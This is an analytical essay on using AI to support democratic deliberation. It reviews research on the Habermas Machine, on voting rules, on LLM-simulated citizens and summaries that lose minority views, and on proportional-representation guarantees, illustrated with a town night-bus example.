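Participants vote only on statements that the machine has predicted they will like. If its prediction from a cleaner's paragraph is wrong, she may never see the statement she would have preferred.

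The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most were recruited through an online site, and a separate sample designed to resemble the population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. Tessler and colleagues also formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

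People who had not taken part judged the machine's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

Groups were also less divided afterwards, and support for the majority's position rose. The minority may have been persuaded, or it may have given way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues later reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but that the statements after the criticisms gave the minority more than its proportional weight. This is encouraging, although it rests on a measure of text similarity that they call imperfect.

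According to the assessment, the machine could be unfair in two ways. The 2024 system did not ensure that the candidate statements covered a wide range of views, and the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who do not write standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants these predictions so that they can correct them. However, people do not always use such opportunities, as Habermolt's users demonstrate.

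Using AI to help run a deliberation may keep some people from joining, and the AI cannot then represent their opinions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### Ninety people and ten

Even a machine that predicts perfectly needs a rule for combining its predictions. In an invented example, 100 residents send the machine their opinions on the night bus. Statement A recommends replacing the bus with a taxi, and statement B recommends keeping it with a new timetable. The machine correctly predicts how everyone would rate both statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ninety people would give A a 6 and B a 5, while the ten who ride the bus would give A a 1 and B a 5.

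| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | 5.5 | 5.0 | A |
| Majority ranking | 90 people prefer it | 10 people prefer it | A |
| Highest minimum rating | 1 | 5 | B |

Everyone at least somewhat agrees with B, but A wins under two of the three rules even though the bus's passengers strongly reject it. With a few more passengers, 21 against 79 others, A's mean would fall to 4.95 and B would win on the mean. A would still win under majority ranking, which doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

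The multiplication rule in resource-rational contractualism is even more sensitive, because moving the baseline by one point changes the winner. If we treat the ratings themselves as gains, A narrowly wins, since 6⁹⁰ × 1¹⁰ is about 1.4 times 5¹⁰⁰. If we measure gains from the bottom of the scale by subtracting 1 from every rating, the passengers gain nothing from A. Its product is then zero, so B wins and the bus survives.

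An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used predicted ratings, and its designers compared a rule that weighted everyone equally with one based only on the most dissatisfied person's rating. The 2024 version uses the Schulze method, which would choose A here. Tessler and colleagues explain that comparing the strength of different people's preferences is questionable, and that doing so may reward exaggeration. Maximising the lowest rating would also let a single angry homeowner overrule 99 other people, so it would be a mistake to adopt that rule just because it gives the right answer here. Other methods choose several statements and guarantee a large enough minority one of its own.

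The machine could avoid choosing between A and B by writing a better statement. If the ninety rated statement C at 6 and the ten rated it at 5, none of the rules in the table would rank A or B above it. In the critique round, the ten can say what such a statement would need to include, but the machine can select one only if it has written it.

Common ground may be harder to find in a very large group. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest finding it first at tables of ten, then among groups of tables, and so on. If our 100 residents sat at ten tables with one passenger at each, the vote at every table would be nine to one for A, and the next stage would start from ten statements in favour of the taxi. If the passengers all sat together, B would go forward from their table and others would have to respond to it. This is a practical reason for letting the cleaners meet separately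 first.

### Does the machine misread Habermas?

The system's designers named it after Habermas because, in their words, he proposed that "when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions, agreement will emerge". Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this misunderstands him. For Habermas, people who argue seriously must be open to reaching agreement, or they are only trying to impose their own position. But the discussion can still succeed if they continue to disagree, and any conclusion must remain open to challenge. A machine that searches for the statement people will endorse most makes agreement the product of discussion, when Habermas only required openness to agreement as a condition of it.

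Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants never exchange reasons, since each writes to the machine and reads its reply. They also did not choose the questions, which a language model generated from the designers' examples. The designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He accepts that a group could use the same system on its own questions. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe also doubts whether an AI that generates consensus produces the right kind of agreement.

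The 2026 assessment does not name either critic, but it offers a partial answer. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. A statement of common ground could include both agreements and disagreements within the group. They add that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise or reject, not binding decisions.

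This answers the charge that the machine must treat agreement as final. It is less convincing as a defense of the actual system, which learned to write statements from examples that participants had rated highly and to select them by predicted endorsement. "We agree that night workers need a safe way home" would probably score well on predicted endorsement. Adding "but we disagree about whether the town should pay for a bus" would make the statement more useful to the council but might make it less popular. If designers want the machine to report disagreements, they should reward it for reporting them accurately.

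The complaint that people don't exchange reasons is harder to answer. Habermas's test of a rule requires people to hear from one another, but a homeowner who uses the machine never hears directly from a cleaner. Asked at a public event whether this was deliberation in Habermas's sense, Michael Henry Tessler, one of the designers, called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with more traditional discussion, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

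Private writing does have one advantage for the cleaners, because their manager can't watch them do it. The town could let people write to the machine first and then discuss its draft together. Anyone who wanted to check what the machine had left out could read the original opinions, unsigned.

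## Do AI simulations and summaries lose minority views?

Town staff who receive a hundred opinions about a night bus can read them all and check what an AI summary left out. They can't do that with ten thousand, so they need to know beforehand which views such systems tend to lose. Researchers have tested simulations by having AI agents answer as members of the public and comparing the answers with real surveys. They have tested summaries by giving a model real opinions and checking how well its summary covers each one.

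A "minority view" can be an opinion that few people hold, or the opinion of a group that others ignore. A homeowner who thinks the night bus attracts foxes has a rare opinion, but nobody has excluded him. The cleaners are both few and easy to ignore. Most evidence about summaries concerns rare opinions, while most evidence about simulations concerns social groups.

### Simulated citizens think alike

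Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created 640 simulated Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each chose one of two positions on each of eight policy questions taken from national surveys of about 5,800 people. The researchers mainly used GPT-6-sol and repeated the test with five other models, all with extended reasoning switched off.

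The agents' opinions were much more lopsided than the public's. These are some of the results for GPT-6-sol:

| Position | Agents who chose it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, rather than higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Easier housing loans, rather than more reserved housing for young families | 98% | 53% |
| Environmental protection before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
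| Tax benefits for families, rather than cash | 11% | 56% |

In the survey, 39% of Koreans preferred higher parental-leave pay, but almost none of the agents did. The agents' answers were off by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, and the average error was at least 21 points in every group.

The agents also varied too little within each group. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two agents matched the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time. If the agents were cleaners, nearly all would want the same thing, and probably none would prefer the taxi.

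Describing each person more fully helped only up to a point. Agents without any description were off by an average of 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the average error to 30 points, but with a full life story it was 31.

### The right differences in the wrong groups

A simulation can also get the average right and assign the opinions to the wrong people. Suppose, for simplicity, that a town has equal numbers of cleaners, homeowners and officials:

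| Support for the night bus | Real survey | Flattened simulation | Misplaced simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Homeowners | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Officials | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Whole town | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both simulations predict the town's average exactly. The flattened one shows no differences between groups. The misplaced one shows differences of the right size, but it attributes the cleaners' enthusiasm for the bus to the officials.

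da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured these faults separately. They used the World Values Survey's questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, and divided respondents into nearly 700 narrow groups. They then tested 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting an answer. Most of the models were open ones with up to 31 billion parameters, but the list included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

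Median accuracy was about 0.83 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.80 that the flattened simulation in the table would score by the same formula. The researchers also measured structure, meaning whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the simulation. A perfect match scores 1 and no relation scores 0. The median structure score was about 0.06, and structure was the weakest part of the result in 159 of the 164 combinations. Some of the survey's differences between such narrow groups must be due to chance, which would lower the score of even a very good simulation, but probably not to as low as 0.06.

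When da Silva and colleagues trained models on Mexican survey answers, the models estimated the overall Mexican average more accurately but represented differences among Mexicans no better.

In the Korean study, the agents did about as well as chance at predicting how demographic groups differed. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. They did no better where the real difference was more than five points. In the survey, 54% of both men and women supported stricter penalties to protect the environment, but only 49% of simulated men and 37% of simulated women did. Simulated people over 60 were the least supportive age group, at 32%, while 53% of real people that age were in favour.

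Researchers disagree about how much a person's identity changes a model's answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, adding four demographic facts raised support for one climate policy from 19% to 89%. But *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which used American survey data, reports that replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of the size of its error. Race had the weakest and least stable effect. Both studies found that identity labels do not reliably move the answers towards the group's actual views.

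### Groups as outsiders see them

Survey answers do not show whether an agent describes a life as the person living it would. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered questions as members of an identity group, while others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers four models' answers resembled more. This gave 24 comparisons for each identity and question.

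One question was about what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two other questions were about topics where identity might affect an opinion, such as immigration. On these, the models sounded more like outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. This pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

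In one answer about immigration, a model speaking as a person with impaired vision apologised for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", although most sighted voters have not observed them either.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Online text seldom identifies its author, so when a passage mentions a group, the writer may well be an outsider. This would explain the result for White people, who rarely remark on their own race. They think the error does more harm to disabled people, because others have often spoken for them. For example, relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people preferred accommodations and less stigma.

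The same researchers argue that training also tends to erase differences within a group, such as those between Black women and White women, because it rewards a model for producing the most likely wording. They report finding this in all four models too, but those models dated from 2023, and the newer survey studies did not repeat the comparison with outsiders' imitations. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also cites research in which seemingly minor changes in how a prompt assigned an identity altered the stereotyping, particularly of marginalized groups.

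### A simulated poll and a real one

Jang and colleagues tested whether even badly chosen agents might learn from one another by putting them into groups of six for three rounds of discussion. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when the researchers ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. This suggests that hearing from other agents had little effect on where those groups ended up. Far fewer agents changed sides when given a one-line reminder of their starting positions.

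The researchers also had a real deliberation to compare. In 2017 a Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built 498 agents for each model from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side:

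| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

The real panel kept its majority for building the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority against building them. A lack of information about the case does not alone explain the difference, since every model could give the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly.

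The simulations therefore lost the majority's view. The agents drifted towards the models' apparent bias wherever they had started, so agents do not necessarily drift towards what most people think. A minority whose view matched that bias would gain from this, so a council could not correct the results by adding a fixed allowance for minorities.

Jang and colleagues also gave each agent an argument against its own position and varied only the supposed source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no source. When it was labeled as the agent's own earlier argument, 81% to 93% changed sides. Even with a good argument, a simulated cleaner would have much less effect than a real one, who can change a discussion by telling the homeowners something they did not know.

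The real panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had summaries and three rounds of discussion. A fuller simulation might come closer, but the agents' opinions were already wrong before the discussion began.

### An index of shared reasoning

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tests whether AI groups reason together as people do, using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks several policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. Each correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

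Suppose a cleaner and a homeowner rate statements such as "The ring road is dangerous" and then rank four options for the night bus:

| | Agreement on statements | Agreement on options | Gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about both | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| They mostly agree on the statements but not the options | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The first pair scores well because their disagreement about the bus matches their disagreement about what matters. The second pair disagrees for some unexplained reason. People can therefore score well on the index by understanding their disagreement, without having to end it.

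It has two limitations for assessing exclusion. Five identical agents would get a perfect score, since all their correlations would be 1. The statements also come from existing public debate, so the list will not include a concern that nobody has yet managed to express.

Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. He used models from five companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on qualities such as respect and justification. But even when the prompt spelled out the norms of deliberation, the index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents' result was consistent with no improvement.

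To measure diversity, he calculated the average distance between participants' full sets of answers. Among people, it fell from 18.8 to 17.6. In AI groups, it rose from about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, to 6.8 or 6.9. In groups that mixed models from different companies, it started at about 9.5.

The starting figure is less surprising given that the agents in each group had identical instructions, with the usual randomness in their answers turned off, and that most groups used five copies of one model. In a small pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles based on real assembly members' answers, and their starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. So designers can make agents differ, although these agents may have differed too much, because each profile described a type of person and real people are more mixed.

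More diversity did not improve the index or make the agents deliberate like people. The human participants had come to agree more about both the policies and the statements behind them, especially the policies. The agents came to agree more about the statements but not about the policies, as if each had chosen its policies first and then adjusted its view of the statements.

Flechtner treats the lack of convergence as a failure, but the increase in distance was tiny, and agents that start out so similar have little room to converge. Convergence can also be bad, since people may move together because the quieter ones give in, as Sanders would suspect, and that would count as progress on the distance measure.

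### What summaries leave out

Summarising citizens' views is easier than simulating them, because real people have already said what they think. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. They trained a separate model on 3,600 human evaluations to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion.

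To study minority views, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes scored lower with every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on the Trump administration's tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers then used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten original questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen opinions scored only 0.001 lower. The gap was very consistent across models, averaging between 0.031 and 0.040 for each, though it was not large. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality.

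The two tests mostly identified different people. One writer who felt like part of a minority said only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many others did. Another had the unusual view that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and a third used AI to help ferment kombucha, but neither of them felt like part of a minority.

A short summary of a thousand opinions should probably leave out rare ones, such as the one about kombucha, so a lower score for rare opinions is not unfair in itself. The study also does not establish that they got less than their proportional share. It is more worrying that summaries miss writers in the first group. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because these writers express themselves with less confidence. If so, the models have a version of the bias that Young described against people who speak tentatively. To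 confirm this, researchers would need to compare how models summarize the same opinion when it is written confidently and when it is written hesitantly.

The scoring model is another reason for doubt, because its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with people's own ratings, and it may detect common opinions more easily than unusual ones.

Zhu and colleagues found no sign that an opinion's place in the list affected how well two of the models covered it. But Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found that order had a large effect. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

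Speakers in the middle of a debate were generally represented worst, and two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out entirely. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while GPT-5 was least affected by speaking order. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention made no difference.

The two results may be compatible. In the American study, a summary could cover an opinion in the middle of the list by mentioning a similar one near the start. In the parliamentary study, the summary had to connect each point with the person who made it. A cleaner who speaks halfway through a hearing could therefore find her point in the summary but not her name. That may be enough if she only wants a pavement, but not if the council needs to know that the person complaining about the ring road walks along it.

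Cunningham and colleagues also found that summaries were less faithful to speakers of less widely used languages, and that several models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties. The language result is hard to interpret because the loss appeared even when the models worked from official English translations. The translators may have lost some of the meaning, or the scoring method may work less well in those languages.

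### When representation improves

Better methods can reduce some of these faults. When Cunningham and colleagues had models summarise each speech separately before combining the summaries, the effect of speaking order shrank in every model, but the differences between languages and parties largely remained.

Better information about people also helps in some cases. In the reactor poll, where agents were given a real respondent's occupation and party as well as age and sex, most models usually identified which of two groups was more favourable when the real difference was over five points. That is much better than in the national surveys, where the result was about chance, but the models still misjudged each group's level of support by 10 to 32 points on average. In the outsiders study, giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers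 closer to those of real members of the group.

People's own detailed accounts may be more useful still. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Park, Zou and colleagues. According to that study's title, simulations grounded in rich self-reports are more accurate and less distorted. This is plausible, since a long interview contains much that nobody could infer from someone's age and region. But it requires interviewing the cleaners, which removes much of the saving from simulating them.

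The Habermas Machine's results were more favourable. After participants criticised the first drafts, its revised statements gave minorities extra weight. A summary may therefore treat minorities quite differently if people can respond to it before it goes to the council.

AI may also look better when compared with the alternatives. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, concede that summaries often underrepresent minority views, but point out that public hearings exclude shift workers and favour confident speakers. A cleaner whose written opinion gets slightly too little space in a summary may still be better off than one who was at work during the hearing. Neither summary study included human summarisers, so we do not know whether a council clerk would have done better.

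### Which groups lose?

The loss of unusual opinions in AI summaries is systematic, since it appeared in all 18 models and on all ten questions. It affects anyone with unusual opinions, but the study did not establish that poor people, women or members of racial minorities lose more than others.

Errors in simulations are just as persistent, but they don't always affect the same groups. Boelaert and colleagues (2025), as described by da Silva and colleagues, found that the groups misrepresented depend on the model and the topic. This makes the errors hard to correct. If a model always understated older people's support for penalties by 20 points, a council could add 20 points. But if it understates older people's support on one question and women's on the next, the council needs a real survey to find out, and would then have little use for the simulation.

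The clearest evidence of harm to particular marginalized groups concerns non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom the 2023 models portrayed largely as outsiders see them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* warns that simulated answers are least trustworthy for racial groups. The evidence about speakers of less common languages is suggestive.

None of these studies gave a summariser the same opinion in two dialects, although the Habermas Machine's designers had raised a similar worry about their own system. The studies also didn't examine whether an omission changed a real decision. None reported separate results for people such as the cleaners, whom others overlook because of their work and hours.

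### Prejudice, missing concepts and averages

These failures have different causes, and some are neither of Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice, testimonial and hermeneutical. Critics sometimes call them all epistemic injustice anyway. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, writes that AI systems commit both kinds.

In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) measure testimonial injustice as the gap between how reliable a speaker is and how much credibility she gets. If a cleaner's passenger counts are right nine times in ten, but a system treats them as right six times in ten, her credibility deficit is 0.3. On their account, such gaps are an injustice only if they are systematic and follow prejudices about identity. A system that discounts everyone's counts by 0.3 is inaccurate, but not unjust in this sense.

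By this standard, a summariser would come closest to testimonial injustice if it gave the same claim less weight because of the writer's dialect or identity. The studies above did not test for that. The gap between languages is the nearest evidence, but faulty translation might explain it. The agents that discounted other participants did so regardless of who those participants were.

The outsiders' portraits are more like hermeneutical injustice. People with impaired vision have their own understanding of their lives, and the model replaced it with what sighted people imagine. A summariser could do something similar by turning "the driver waits until he sees a door open" into "passengers value customer service". Every word of the summary might be defensible, but it would lose the cleaners' idea of safety. Researchers could test for this by asking people whether a summary kept the meaning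 of their own terms, a narrower question than whether it represented their opinion.

Averaging is neither kind of injustice, because leaving the kombucha out of a summary doesn't involve disbelieving anyone or lacking the words for fermentation. But it can still do serious harm when the few people affected have the most at stake. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, imagine a simulated town hall on flood insurance. The agents representing renters, planners and rural residents all settle on one subsidy plan and speak of "equity", but none of them mentions that people might lose their homes. Li and colleagues call this an illusion of consensus. A council that acted on it would treat the renters unfairly, even if nobody was prejudiced against them.

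The comparison with human injustice is weaker when we ask who did wrong. Fricker's testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced listener, but a language model may have no attitudes, only statistical patterns from what people have written. Lockwood could answer that a stereotype can influence even people who reject it, so the injustice doesn't depend on the listener's sincere beliefs. That is a fair reply about the effect on the speaker, but we blame human listeners because they could have taken more care, and it is doubtful that a model could. Fricker's hermeneutical injustice fits machines better because it doesn't require a culprit. Quaresmini and colleagues also accept that their formula captures only part of the wrong.

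The people who deploy the system are easier to hold responsible. If an official simulates the views of the cleaners in his building instead of asking them, because he assumes they have nothing to add, he does them the pre-emptive testimonial injustice that Fricker described, even if the simulation is accurate. If he knows that such simulations often assign opinions to the wrong groups and still presents the result to the council as the cleaners' view, he also misleads the council.

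## How could AI-supported deliberation be designed and judged to meet these criticisms?

A town that wanted AI to help with its bus hearing could describe a perfect discussion and then adjust the software until the results came close to it. Researchers on fairness in machine learning have mostly worked this way, and have run into several of the problems Mills and Sen described.

### Fairness as distance from an ideal

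Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or parole can treat groups unequally. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) describe the usual remedy in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. Researchers pick an ideal, such as that an applicant's sex should make no difference. They turn it into a measure, such as the gap between women's and men's acceptance rates, and alter the system to shrink the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton call this small-scale ideal theory because it treats the distance from parity as the injustice.

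One example uses real data on admissions to graduate study in computer science. The system could not use applicants' sex but had to accept women and men at equal rates, so it favoured applicants who resembled women in other ways. In practice, this meant favouring applicants in subfields that many women had already chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This closed the gap in admission rates, but women applying in subfields with few women, who most needed help, did worse.

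Measures of this kind also miss injustices that do not involve a comparison. A judge who refuses parole to everybody, whatever the facts, is unjust but treats all groups equally. The measures ignore causes too. A parity measure treats the gap in representation between white and Asian students at American universities the same way as the gap between white and Black students, although the first arose despite discrimination and the second because of it.

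A designer of deliberation software could easily repeat these mistakes, for example by equalising speaking time with a timer and ignoring uptake.

Fazelpour and Lipton prefer an approach from Elizabeth Anderson's 2010 book *The Imperative of Integration*. Investigators start from a complaint, find out what causes the problem, and work out who should fix it. They still use ideals, but treat them as hypotheses about what would solve the problem and revise them if the solution fails. Anderson describes the method as pragmatist in her 2014 *Reply to Critics of The Imperative of Integration*.

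In the town, the complaint might be that nobody responds to what the cleaners say. One hypothesis is that people will respond if they don't know who is speaking. If the cleaners write anonymously and still get no response, the council should try something else, even if anonymity seems like part of a perfect discussion.

This approach depends on somebody complaining and being believed, so it may miss a cleaner who has learned to ask for nothing. Measures of inequality can help, and Fazelpour and Lipton accept them as a way to find situations that need investigating, as long as nobody treats a good score as proof of justice.

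### Mills's charge and the researchers

Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, extends the criticism from fairness measures to AI ethics as a field. Estrada asks why the field has published so much but changed so little in industry, and seeks an explanation that does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Researchers come from many disciplines, and they can agree that fairness is good much more easily than they can agree on what it requires in a particular case. They also benefit from the industry's money, which makes it more comfortable to criticise a particular algorithm than the labour conditions behind the profits.

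Estrada applies Mills's suspicion about philosophers to researchers, and the argument has the same weakness, since it gives little evidence about why researchers choose their topics. The advice to start from the people a technology affects is good whatever the researchers' motives.

Later writers have disagreed about how much of the ideal approach to keep. A survey, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), reports that researchers had explored the non-ideal approach less than the ideal one. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) continues Estrada's line of argument, arguing that reforms fail if they change the algorithm but not the power structures around it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) keeps an ideal distribution but asks whether some groups fall further short of it than others. That question is also useful for judging summaries. A summary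 that omits a tenth of everyone's points is imperfect, but the town should find out why if it omits a twentieth of the homeowners' points and a third of the cleaners'.

Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, distinguishes six non-ideal approaches, including one based on Sen's comparisons, and thinks they can complement the ideal one. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that developers of language models already work non-ideally. People judge which of a model's answers is better, and developers use those judgments to improve the model without first defining perfect justice. This description is fair, but Pattison expressly sets aside the charge of ideology. The quality of the judgments depends on who makes them, and raters who have never needed a night bus may not notice when an answer leaves out the people who do.

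### What AI could help with

Software might remove some obstacles at the bus hearing, such as its inconvenient hour and the manager in the front row, and help cleaners who speak little English. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can translate, simplify difficult language and read text aloud. Online platforms can check people's identities while letting them write under pseudonyms, and can allocate turns automatically.

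Some experiments have been encouraging. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest rephrasings to people discussing politics across party lines, which improved the conversations without shifting participants' views on policy. Behrendt and colleagues (2025) found that recommending comments to users of a discussion platform increased participation and improved their opinion of the discussion.

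Young would probably have had mixed feelings about the rephrasing tool. If it suggests calmer wording to an angry cleaner, it teaches her to use the style that listeners already reward. The town could instead use the tool to help the homeowner, by showing a plain restatement of the cleaner's point next to her own angry words.

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype in which a person argues privately with an AI that takes the opposing view. They think this makes facing disagreement less socially risky. But a homeowner who uses it, like one who writes privately to the Habermas Machine, doesn't hear directly from anyone who rides the bus.

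The strongest argument for AI may be its low cost. Deliberative Polls rarely involve more than a few hundred people, because they need venues and trained moderators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) estimates that the computing for an AI-supported deliberation would cost $8 for 500 people and $800 for 50,000, or less than two cents per person. Human review would take half an hour for the smaller group and more than 24 hours for the larger one.

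Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence shows components working in carefully designed settings but doesn't show that they work reliably everywhere. The benefits also mainly concern external exclusion. Even if a cleaner could take part during her break and in her own language, the others could still ignore her.

### How large must a minority be?

If the council asks for a single statement, ninety people who prefer a taxi can easily outweigh ten who need the bus. It could instead ask for several statements and guarantee one to every group above a certain size. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) define such a guarantee, called balanced justified representation, in *Generative Social Choice*.

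Suppose *n* people are to share a list of *k* statements. The organisers match each person to one statement, so that each statement has about *n*/*k* people. The list fails if there is some possible statement, and some rating, such that:

- at least *n*/*k* people would all give that statement the rating or higher; and
- all of those people give the statement they were matched with a lower rating.

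With 100 people and five statements, a like-minded group therefore needs 20 members to have a claim. With ten statements, it needs 10. Suppose that ten passengers would all give 7 out of 7 to "Keep the bus until there is a pavement":

| Statements on the list | Members a group needs | What the ten passengers are owed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | Nothing |
| 10 | 10 | At least one of them gets a statement she rates 7 |
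| 20 | 5 | At least six of them get statements they rate 7 |

In the second row, one well-matched passenger is enough, because the other nine are too few to have a claim. In the last row, five badly matched passengers would have a claim, so at most four can be badly matched. Whoever sets the length of the list therefore decides whether it must represent the passengers. An official who wants only five statements can leave the passengers out without breaking the rule.

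The definition covers every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of, so a list could in principle fail because it omitted a concern the cleaners had not yet put into words. But Fish and colleagues' proof that their method satisfies the guarantee assumes that a language model can always find the best statement for a group and knows how each person would rate it. This is the full-information assumption again, applied to a language model instead of ideal deliberators. In their tests, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. They had no way to measure how far its statements fell short of the best possible ones.

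In a test of the method on abortion policy, a model wrote five statements based on the views of 100 Americans, and a new sample of 100 rated them. Each person was then matched to one statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". A simpler list, which GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request, did nearly as well, with 78 people choosing one of those two high ratings and three rating their statement below "well".

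Five people in the new sample would have preferred a statement from the simpler list that called for criminalising abortion in all cases, but a group needed 20 people to claim a statement. The people who rated the statements were not those whose answers had produced them, so the trial also does not show whether anyone recognised their own words.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, go further and divide up the words in proportion to how many people hold each opinion. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, they think a list that gives both equal space could be "highly misleading", so the majority should get nine-tenths of the words. In a 100-word report on the views of 100 residents, the ten passengers would get ten words, just enough to say "The ring road has no pavement, so keep the bus."

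This makes sense if the council wants to know how common each opinion is, but less sense if it wants to know who would be harmed, because the rule depends only on how many people share an opinion. Ten people who want the buses painted green have the same claim as ten who walk home in the road. If only two cleaners have time to write, they have no claim unless the list has at least fifty statements. Cleaners who keep their answers short because they expect officials to doubt them also give the model little information for predicting their views.

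For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and adopt the model's list only if the vote reveals no group with an unmet claim. This would let people check the model's work, but a neglected group could block the list only if it were large enough.

### Answering back

A round of criticism can help groups too small for a proportional claim, because one good objection may be enough to change a draft. Such rounds helped minorities in the Habermas Machine's experiments. Zaghouani would also require every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming an unresolved conflict within the group. A view could count as a minority view if few people held it or if participants said the draft neglected it.

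In Zaghouani's worked example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them argue for disability access. Under the proportional rule, those 12 would need a list of at least 17 statements. Here the software warns that the draft covers their views poorly. One of the 12 objects that a clause promises "inclusive design" but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the group's main point. The software offers three new wordings, and the objector chooses one.

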